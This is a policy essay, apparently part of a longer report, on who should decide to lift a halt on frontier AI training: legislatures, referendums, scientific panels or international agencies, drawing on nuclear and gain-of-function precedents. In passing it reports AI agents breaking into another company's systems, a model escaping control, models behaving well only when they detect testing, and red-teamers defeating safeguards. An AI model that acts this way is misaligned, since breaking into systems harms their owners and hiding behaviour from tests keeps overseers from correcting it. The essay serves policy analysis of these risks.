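Nuclear regulators understood reactors well. Within four weeks of the accident at Unit 2, the Commission's staff had identified design and procedural changes for similar reactors. Bernthal could compare Unit 1 with 93 other American plants that already had permission to run. When a frontier developer asks to restart a training run, the finished model may be more capable than any that people have used, and nobody can yet explain in comparable detail how it will behave. Raising a reactor's power in steps is also more informative than testing a half-trained model, because engineers can calculate how the reactor should behave at the next level. Tests of a half-trained model are useful, but they may miss abilities that appear only later in training.

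Safety standards for nuclear plants and AI models also differ. Japan's Authority wrote its rules in about ten months because it could draw on decades of engineering and on international practice. The rules specify physical things that inspectors can measure, such as the height of a sea wall. Earlier nuclear rules had failed to prevent the accidents that led to both halts, but investigators could trace those accidents to particular valves, procedures and waves. For AI, there is no agreed test yet to show that a highly capable model will not deceive its developers.

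Nobody could have secretly moved Three Mile Island's Unit 1 to another country and started it there, and the Commission also had an office with eleven professionals at the site. By contrast, a saved copy of a model fits on ordinary storage devices, and its owner or a thief could resume training wherever there were enough suitable chips. A regulator therefore has to watch both the company it has stopped and computers that may be outside its territory.

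The greatest difference is competition. While Unit 1 was shut, its customers paid more for electricity from elsewhere, but no rival built a more dangerous reactor as a result. The Commission could therefore take six years without making the original hazard worse. If a regulator kept Corvid idle for even one year, its competitors might train several stronger models with the same flaw, and the halt would have removed only Corvid's share of the danger. Stopping every developer in the country, as Japan stopped every reactor, would prevent this among domestic rivals but not foreign ones. An AI regulator thus has much less time to decide, even though it must learn more to decide well.

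## Giving the decision to a legislature or to the voters

When three Pennsylvania counties voted against restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could disregard the result because Congress had told it to consider only safety. A legislature that halts frontier AI could instead decide for itself whether to lift the halt, or let the voters decide.

### Expiry, repeal and the legislative veto

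A legislature can pass a halt that expires on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it. Delaying or blocking the renewal bill then helps anyone who wants development to resume. In the United States, a congressional committee can decline to take up the bill, 41 of the 100 senators can usually keep it from a vote, and the president can veto it. From the early 1980s, Congress kept much of the American coast closed to new oil drilling by repeatedly adding a one-year ban to its spending bills. It let the ban lapse in September 2008, five weeks before a general election, after gasoline prices had reached a record.

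If the halt lasts until the legislature votes to end it, the same obstacles help those who want it to continue. Forty-one senators could keep development stopped, and an outdated halt could survive because nobody wanted to spend time repealing it.

A legislature can also let an agency decide when the halt ends, but reserve a period in which to overrule it. Delay favors the halt until the agency decides to end it, and then favors the restart, because the agency's decision takes effect if the legislature does nothing.

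Congress can't use the simplest version of this veto, in which one house overrules the agency. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives alone had voted to overturn the immigration service's decision to let a former student, Jagdish Chadha, stay in the country. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both houses and sending it to the president. To stop an AI regulator from lifting a halt, both houses would have to pass a resolution. A president who wanted the restart could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to enact the resolution anyway. The congressional override that Conner proposes would face the same limit.

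Congress could get around this by requiring approval instead of disapproval, so that the regulator's finding takes effect only if both houses pass a bill accepting it. To keep a committee from blocking the bill, the law could require a vote by a fixed date and bar amendments, as Congress has done for trade agreements. Either house could still change that procedure later, since each controls its own rules.

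### California's nuclear halt

California's 1976 law on nuclear power, still in force, combines an agency's finding with a legislative veto (LegalFix, *Section 25524.2*). The state may not certify a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level waste exists and has federal approval. The commission must report this finding to the legislature, with reasons. It may begin certifying plants 100 legislative days later, unless a majority of the members of either house votes to reject the finding. A companion section on reprocessing nuclear fuel requires a house that rejects a finding to give its reasons and, as far as possible, guidance (CounselStack). An AI law could usefully copy this requirement, because a developer would then know what to fix.

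The commission has never made the finding, so the legislature has never had one to reject. Pacific Gas and Electric, which had hoped to build ten plants along the coast, challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1983. Opponents have also tried to change the law in the legislature, where half a dozen bills have failed in twenty years, according to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), which defends the law. One would have repealed the section, according to LegiScan's *CA AB65*. Another would have amended it, but a committee postponed its hearing in April 2025 and the bill died the following January, according to LegiScan's *CA AB305* (2025). In April 2026 the Assembly's natural resources committee killed the latest attempt, AB 2647. Neither of the last two bills reached a vote of the full Assembly, so a few committee members in effect decided that the halt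 would continue.

Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* quotes a campaigner who says the country is no closer to a responsible solution for nuclear waste than it was fifty years ago. The campaigner sees this as a reason to keep the halt, but it also shows a weakness in the law. Only the federal government can meet the law's condition for lifting the halt, and people who dislike reactors can prolong it by opposing every proposed waste site. The condition also doesn't depend on how safely a reactor runs, so a much safer design would still be illegal. Legislators who write a condition for resuming AI development should check who could prevent it from being met.

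The law exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. This probably made the halt easier to sustain, because Californians didn't have to give up electricity they already used. A halt on new training runs that left existing models on sale would have a similar advantage.

### Taiwan's referendum

Taiwan shut its last working reactor, Maanshan 2, on 17 May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired under the government's policy of phasing out nuclear power. Three days later, the opposition-controlled legislature called a referendum on restarting the plant. According to Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025), the question was whether Maanshan should keep running if the responsible authority confirmed that it was safe. The referendum thus let voters decide whether they wanted the plant but left the decision about its safety to officials.

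On 23 August, 4,341,432 people voted to restart the Taiwanese reactor and 1,511,693 voted against, according to IFES (2025), an organisation that tracks elections. The restart won 74% of the valid votes but failed because it needed yes votes from a quarter of all registered electors, or about 5 million people (Dalton, 2025, *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor*). This rule applies to yes votes, though news reports often call it a turnout threshold. Turnout was 29.5%, but only 21.7% of electors voted yes. At that turnout, supporters would have needed about 85% of the valid votes, so opponents could defeat the restart by staying at home.

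In *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, Li, Ho and Chen attribute the low turnout partly to fatigue from a major recall election held less than a month earlier. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform, an anti-nuclear group, calls the result unrepresentative in its statement *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected* and points out that this was the first national referendum held without a public petition. Supporters were only about 660,000 votes short, so holding the referendum on general election day might well have changed the outcome.

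After the referendum failed, President Lai Ching-te said that Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it was shown to be safe, which many Taiwanese took as a softening of the phase-out, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short*. In November 2025 the economy ministry found that restarting two plants was feasible, according to World Nuclear Association's *Taiwan, China*. The same page notes that in 2018 voters had called on the government to cancel the legal amendment behind the phase-out, but the policy stayed in effect. Neither vote settled the policy, so anyone planning a referendum on an AI halt should specify what the government must do after each result, and how soon.

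### Should elected bodies decide?

The main argument for a legislature is that a dangerous AI system puts everyone at risk, that people should consent before others expose them to a grave risk, and that elected bodies are the practical way for millions of people to give that consent.

The claim about risk is strong for a model that might escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay that opposes developing superintelligence without a global consensus, argues that everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. The claim is weaker for a narrow halt, such as one over a flaw in a single model's safeguards. A long halt can also harm people, for example by delaying new medicines.

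Taken literally, the demand for consent would give every person a veto, and somebody would always object. Governments let aircraft fly over people who never agreed to it. A more reasonable demand is that people at risk have a fair say in whether to accept the risk. A vote in an elected legislature can meet this demand even for those on the losing side, provided they regard the vote as fair.

Few legislators could judge a safety case for a training run. They could decide how much risk the public should accept and leave a regulator to judge whether a particular run stays within that limit, much as Taiwan's referendum separated the two questions. As with the AI Futures Project's proposed risk limit, however, whoever estimates the risk would have much of the power. The legislature would do better to vote after the regulator has published its findings, because voting in advance means accepting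 a risk before anyone has described it.

Congress represents only about 4% of the world's people. It can refuse a risk on behalf of its own citizens without exposing anyone abroad to it, but it can't accept one on behalf of people who never elected it. A national legislature therefore has a better claim to a veto than to sole power to lift a halt. American voters are divided over how much to involve other countries. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% of 1,002 registered voters favored coordinating with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% preferred that the United States act independently.

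Elections can also make politicians neglect distant dangers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A legislator who votes to lift a halt too early may lose few votes unless something goes wrong before the next election. The economic costs of a halt, by contrast, appear quickly. When four leading AI companies endorsed a potential pause in September 2026, markets around the world dipped the following Monday, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). A law could slightly reduce this pressure by scheduling renewal votes soon after elections.

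### Whom the public trusts

Voters may want a say in AI without wanting Congress to have the final say. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which supporters of both parties preferred that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, decide AI's future. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, founded the organisation that commissioned the poll. The question also favoured the public, since few people would choose billionaires to decide.

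Respondents agree less when questions offer more options. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, and the most common answer was "none of the above". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, found scientific organisations and regulators ahead of AI companies. However, Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which the technology industry came first by a narrow margin. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that neither political party had the trust of even a quarter of adults on the issue.

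| Poll | Sample | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | None of the above, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | International scientific organisations, national regulators, independent scientific organisations, AI companies |
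| Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Which party would do a better job of handling AI | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |

The answer choices probably explain much of the disagreement. The Fox News results include no scientific body, which may have increased support for the industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the industry's leaders, so the industry's lead in the Fox News results doesn't mean that people trust them. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option.

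None of the four polls included a question about who should lift a halt, and only the Fox News poll mentioned Congress. That poll's 24% figure is therefore weak evidence against giving Congress the decision. Still, it gives little reason to think most Americans would regard a vote in Congress as their own consent.

### Measuring "strong public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, proposed a ban with no fixed end on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The full statement, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also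 "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The statement gives the public a veto, since the ban would continue if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if scientists agreed it was safe. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether the public supported lifting the ban, or how. Japan's custom of waiting for local consent before restarting nuclear reactors shows how long a restart can take when no law defines the consent required.

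The institute's own survey is one possible measure. Bryson Gillette classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI, 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows that the 64% combines the 30% of adults who thought nobody should ever develop it with the 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. If scientists agreed that those conditions had been met, many in the second group might change sides, and support could rise from 16% to as much as 50% without anyone changing their principles. A survey taken before the evidence exists therefore can't show whether the public would accept a restart.

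A public education campaign might not increase support for ending the halt either. Among people who scored highest on a test of what current AI can do, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest.

Whoever writes the question could also word it to produce a majority for a halt or against one. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a pending bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Quinnipiac poll that month offered four options on the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down.

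A law that relied on public buy-in would have to specify in advance what to ask, whom to ask and how much support is enough. For example, it could set the wording of the question and require 60% support in two national surveys three months apart, both taken after the regulator had published its evidence. The gap between surveys would make it harder for a single frightening incident or advertising campaign to decide the result. A referendum would give more people a direct say, but legislators would have to choose whether to measure support as a share of those who voted or of the whole electorate. In a Taiwanese referendum, 74% of those who voted were in favor, but they made up less than 22% of the electorate.

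Even a careful national survey would miss most of the people at risk. The statement refers to "public" support without naming a country. If it means the world's public, pollsters would have to survey people in many countries, including some where disagreeing with the government is dangerous.

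## Giving the decision to a panel of scientists

The Future of Life Institute's statement requires "broad scientific consensus", as well as public support, before anyone may develop superintelligence. Somebody would have to judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, and the obvious way is to appoint a panel. Its members could follow technical evidence that most legislators can't, but whoever appoints them may be able to decide the outcome by choosing the members.

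### Advising, approving and deciding alone

The nine scientists who review Corvid's restart might advise the regulator, hold a veto over its decision, or replace it and decide alone. An advisory panel is the easiest to appoint, because a regulator who picks the wrong people can ignore them and consult others. If the panel has a veto, whoever appoints it can prolong the halt by choosing very cautious members or leaving seats empty, so the law should fix the number of seats, the members' terms and a deadline for filling vacancies. If the panel decides alone, its members exercise government power, so in the United States they would probably count as officers. The president, a court or a department head would have to appoint them, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss them. The president might therefore control the membership of a panel that Congress created to keep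 politicians out of the decision.

Conflicts of interest also matter more as the panel gains power. An adviser who owns shares in Corvid can still be useful if the regulator knows about the shares. On a panel with a veto, shares in one of Corvid's rivals are a bigger worry, because the member could vote to keep Corvid idle. A panel that decides alone should exclude people who own shares in Corvid or its rivals. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so strict rules leave fewer qualified candidates.

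When a panel only advises, the public can hold the regulator responsible for the decision. If the panel has a veto, it and the regulator can each blame the other for a halt that drags on. If the panel decides alone, it can't blame the regulator, but voters can't remove its members, so the law would at least have to make them publish their votes and reasons.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have several times faced the question of who should restart dangerous research. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. The National Academy of Sciences backed them, but they had no legal power, and laboratories complied voluntarily.

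In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. That is probably why *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012), a news story about a later moratorium, dates this one from 1974 to 1976.

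Many of the scientists who lifted the halt stood to gain, because they wanted to use the technique in their own work. Stanford had also applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium. But scientists had started the halt voluntarily, and they lifted it only partly. The feared epidemics did not happen, which mostly supports their judgement, though nobody at Asilomar could have been sure they wouldn't.

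### Flu researchers end their own halt

In late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, were preparing to publish experiments on H5N1 bird flu. They had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had infected few people but killed more than half of them. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues signed a statement announcing a 60-day pause in such research (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). They later extended it. A year after the announcement, the 39 original signatories and one more scientist declared the pause over, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

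Fouchier and Kawaoka thus helped end a halt on their own experiments. Their letter argued that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close. The United States was still writing its rules, but Fouchier said the group hadn't waited because nobody knew how long that would take, CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. Anthony Fauci agreed that the research should resume, but he was hardly neutral, since he directed the institute that had funded both teams' experiments, the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* noted.

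Self-interest doesn't explain everything the researchers did, because they extended a 60-day pause to a year. Their letter also had less force than it seemed to. Within weeks, Fouchier could restart the part of his work that NIH didn't fund, but Kawaoka had to wait for the American funding rules, which came out on 21 February 2013.

Those rules gave the US health department a veto over individual projects. Its reviewers could stop NIH from funding an experiment but couldn't require NIH to fund one. They had to apply seven criteria, and the most important, in Epstein's view, was that the altered virus could have evolved naturally. Otherwise, researchers might create the only source of the disease they were trying to prevent.

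### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. On 17 October the White House stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The accidents hadn't involved such experiments, but they showed that even leading laboratories made mistakes. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security.

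The pause would last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. Officials had to finish a review, but they did not have to find that the research was safe. The main advisers were the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whose 25 voting members come from fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. They could also draw on a risk-benefit analysis by a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific. That analysis was much closer to what Ebright had wanted in 2013.

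The board gave its advice in May 2016, but the pause lasted another 19 months while officials turned the advice into policy. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a new framework for reviewing projects and NIH told applicants in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) that funding could resume.

The officials who lifted this halt had less to gain than Fouchier and Kawaoka because they weren't going to run the experiments. NIH still had an institutional interest, since it exists to support research and had funded the work that started the controversy. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some laboratory scientists were relieved and planned to resume their work, but those scientists had not made the decision.

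The pause worked by withholding public money, so it didn't cover privately funded laboratories. A similar measure would barely affect frontier AI, because companies pay for their own training runs. A scientific panel for AI would need the backing of a regulator or a law, or the companies' agreement to follow its decisions.

### Could the existing AI panels rule on a halt?

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country or employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest. They write an annual summary of existing research, and shorter briefs when they see a need, but may not prescribe policy or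 cover military AI.

The UN Secretary-General chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

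The panel published a preliminary report in July and its first brief on 21 September. The brief examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusion that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents. The brief came out the day after OpenAI began its second pause. It could have informed OpenAI's decision to restart ten days later, but the panel had no power over it.

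The panel can't rule on a halt. The United Nations states that the panel is not a regulatory body and will not set rules. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027, but Assembly resolutions generally don't bind governments. The panel synthesises other people's research, so it would need new staff and legal access to models before it could judge a particular training run. Its broad membership gives it a better claim to speak for the world than any national regulator has, but one of the two countries whose companies build almost all the leading models voted against appointing it.

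Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a separate series of scientific reports, which Bengio also chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. China is on the published list of nominating countries, but the United States isn't. The report makes no policy recommendations, its country nominees give only technical feedback, and Bengio has final responsibility for it, so it has no body that could vote on a restart. The report also finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. That finding would matter to any panel voting on a restart.

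The UN panel and the report are less independent of each other than they look. Besides Bengio, two panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. If both the panel and the report concluded that development could safely resume, a government should not treat their conclusions as entirely independent.

### Finke's expert council

Finke considers a treaty that would let member states relax a halt only with the approval of a council of AI safety experts. The states might ask the council how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years if development were unrestricted, and how much the treaty would reduce that risk. Finke sees two problems with asking such a broad question.

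States and experts may focus on different risks. A government might worry most about unemployment, for instance, and the council about loss of control. States may also tolerate different levels of risk. Even if all agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 1%, one government might take that chance for new medicines and economic growth while another refused. Finke expects governments to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less likely to join the treaty.

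The alternative is to ask the council narrower technical questions. States could agree in advance on a list of problems that developers must solve, as the Millennium Prize Problems set specific challenges for mathematicians. Developers might have to prove a limit on the probability that a system produces harmful output, explain its outputs using a complete set of features that people can understand, or show that skilled, well-paid testers can't make the system misbehave.

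Finke describes an experiment that shows how much the exact question put to a council matters. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but none in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A council asked only whether anyone could defeat every safeguard would have given opposite answers before and after the public challenge.

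Narrower questions leave more of the value judgements to governments, which choose the questions. But experts could answer every question correctly and still approve a dangerous run because governments had left out an important one. Finke warns that none of the suggested conditions is enough by itself. A council should therefore be able to report dangers its questions don't cover, even if governments don't let it veto a restart on those grounds.

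Finke's final recommendation leaves the decision with governments. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the halt, and the treaty's members would decide whether to accept them. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

### When the experts disagree

AI researchers differ widely about the danger. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The incidents and pauses of 2026 may have changed many minds since then. Finke still expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority.

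Opinion is so divided that even a fair lottery could produce very different panels. If organisers drew Corvid's nine scientists at random from that survey's respondents, those who saw at least a 10% chance would form a majority between about 22% and 53% of the time. Many prominent researchers have made their views public, so an official who picks the panel could choose nine well-qualified people and be fairly confident of their answer without speaking to them again.

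The biosecurity board's vote on Fouchier's paper shows that a few appointments can change a panel's decision. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out sensitive details. In March 2012, after seeing a revised version, it voted 12 to 6 to recommend publication in full. If four of the twelve had voted with the minority, the vote would have been 10 to 8 against. Ebright complained to CIDRAP that handpicked panelists had dominated that year's meetings about the research, and that some of the scientists and funders who took part had potential conflicts of interest.

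Scientists may also disagree about what to do when risks are uncertain. In 2014 the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had made a credible assessment of the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work could be done safely and that such assessments were hard to make accurately. Both groups knew that the risks were hard to measure, but only the first thought this was a reason to wait. A law can settle that part of the argument by specifying who bears the burden of proof, so that the answer doesn't depend on which scientists are on the panel.

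Balancing a panel by country, gender and discipline, as the UN does, doesn't ensure a balance of opinion about risk. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't question those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea.

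They also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and under its disclaimer no member has to endorse every point. That may be adequate for a general survey of AI, but a regulator deciding on a restart needs to know who disagrees and why. Suppose seven of Corvid's nine scientists put the risk of another escape below 1%, and two put it at 20% because they suspect that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. An agreed statement might describe the risk as low. If the regulator had all nine estimates and the reasons for them, it could ask Corvid for evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

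## Giving the decision to an international agency

When several countries halt frontier AI development together, a single national regulator can't end the halt without breaking the agreement. The countries have to decide jointly, which they could do by setting up an international agency. No agency has that power today, and the UN's scientific panel isn't allowed to prescribe policy. Anyone designing such an agency therefore has to work from a few recent proposals and the bodies that oversee nuclear material and chemical weapons.

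### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026). The ban would therefore stop frontier development, and resuming it would require raising the limit.

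An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement. The Council would start with only the United States and China as members, though they could admit others. It would set policy and the budget, and appoint the Technical Body's Director-General. The Technical Body's staff would track chips, review training runs and test models. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and any member could veto a decision of the Technical Body.

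Suppose Corvid wants to train a model with five times the permitted compute. The Director-General could propose a higher limit, and either Washington or Beijing could block it. It is less clear what would happen if neither reacted. One article lets the Technical Body change the limit subject to a veto, which suggests that the higher limit would then take effect. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that relaxing the limits requires consensus on the Council, so silence would preserve the old limit. A final text would have to specify which rule applies, because that determines whether a government can let development resume without openly approving it.

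The Director-General could also change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. This power is presumably meant for lowering the limit, for example after a discovery that makes smaller runs dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so one country could undo an emergency restriction by withholding its approval.

Corvid might instead ask for an exemption. The Director-General could authorise runs above the limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities he or she considered safe, unless a Council member vetoed the exemption. A lenient Director-General could let a good deal of development resume this way without any change to the official limit.

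Smaller runs, down to a hundredth of the limit, would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the data center. If a run later showed worrying capabilities, the Technical Body could pause it until they judged it safe to continue. The technical staff would make this restart decision themselves, though a Council member could presumably still veto it.

The Council would have to amend the agreement to end the ban on superintelligence itself. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. The agreement has no end date, so the ban would continue until the United States, China and any later Council members all agreed to lift it.

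### Does the draft have an exit plan?

The articles include no test for deciding when more powerful AI would be safe enough. In the paper that accompanies them, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over many years, and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might need strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Finke warns that if the project had to include a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

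Some people who would rather continue development under tight control have objected that the draft has no exit plan. A defender replied that the draft creates a governing body, which can judge credible safety cases when researchers produce them. The defender argued that a more specific plan would be artificial, because the people who eventually decide will know much more than anyone does now.

The draft does have a way to end the halt, as the defender says, but without an agreed standard, two rival governments could disagree about what makes a safety case credible, and each might be stricter with the other's companies. They could at least agree at the start on what a safety case must contain, even if they decided later what it would take to pass.

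The critics also worry that the halt would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it. The draft restricts large training runs and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The critics think researchers could learn how to make AI safe faster by studying stronger models under strict controls. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because an AI capable enough to solve the hardest alignment problems might already be too dangerous to use. As a compromise, the draft's defender suggested that researchers who needed more compute for an experiment could ask the international body for it after an independent panel had confirmed the need. The exemption for safety evaluations could allow this, but the halt could last much longer if the Council took a year to answer each request.

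### Finke's five-year term

Finke would have the new organisation write the test, and would give it five years to propose conditions for relaxing the halt. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Finke borrows this approach from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed to cut the emissions that damaged it. Unlike the emissions cuts, the restrictions on AI would begin at once, and governments would decide later how to end them.

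Finke wants the treaty's members to approve the conditions because an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict. The organisation would then judge whether developers had met the conditions. In Finke's model, meeting a condition raises the compute limit, so the organisation's finding could apparently let development resume without another vote by governments.

If members couldn't agree on conditions, the halt would lapse unless they agreed to the two-year extension that Finke allows. A country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the term to run out. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a country on the Council that wanted the halt to continue would only have to refuse to change it.

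Finke's default is hard to defend on safety grounds. Governments' failure to agree after five years on what would make development safe is hardly a reason to let it resume. The better argument for a fixed term is political. Finke expects governments to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out, so a halt that lapses after five years may be easier to negotiate than one that another country can prolong indefinitely.

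### Who raises the limit under Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which also proposed the limits on American companies, published an international plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it. The group's recommended course, which its *AI 2040* calls Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

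Under Plan A, all new training stops, then resumes under joint American and Chinese rules after long negotiations, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. They would stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

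So the two governments would decide when to raise the ceiling, but the plan includes no procedure for settling disagreements between them. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, the two leaders threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

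*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this episode, argues that international agreements are supposed to replace such contests of strength with rules. Its author suspects the omission is deliberate, because any procedure acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but that even without one, the plan would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

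That may be true, but if the two leaders had failed to agree, the Chinese company could presumably have gone ahead, because under Plan A a new technique is legal until governments ban it. Under the MIRI draft, the same stalemate would have stopped the company, because any run large enough to need approval may use only techniques on an approved list.

| Proposal | Who would propose a change | Who would have to agree | If they don't agree |
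|---|---|---|---|
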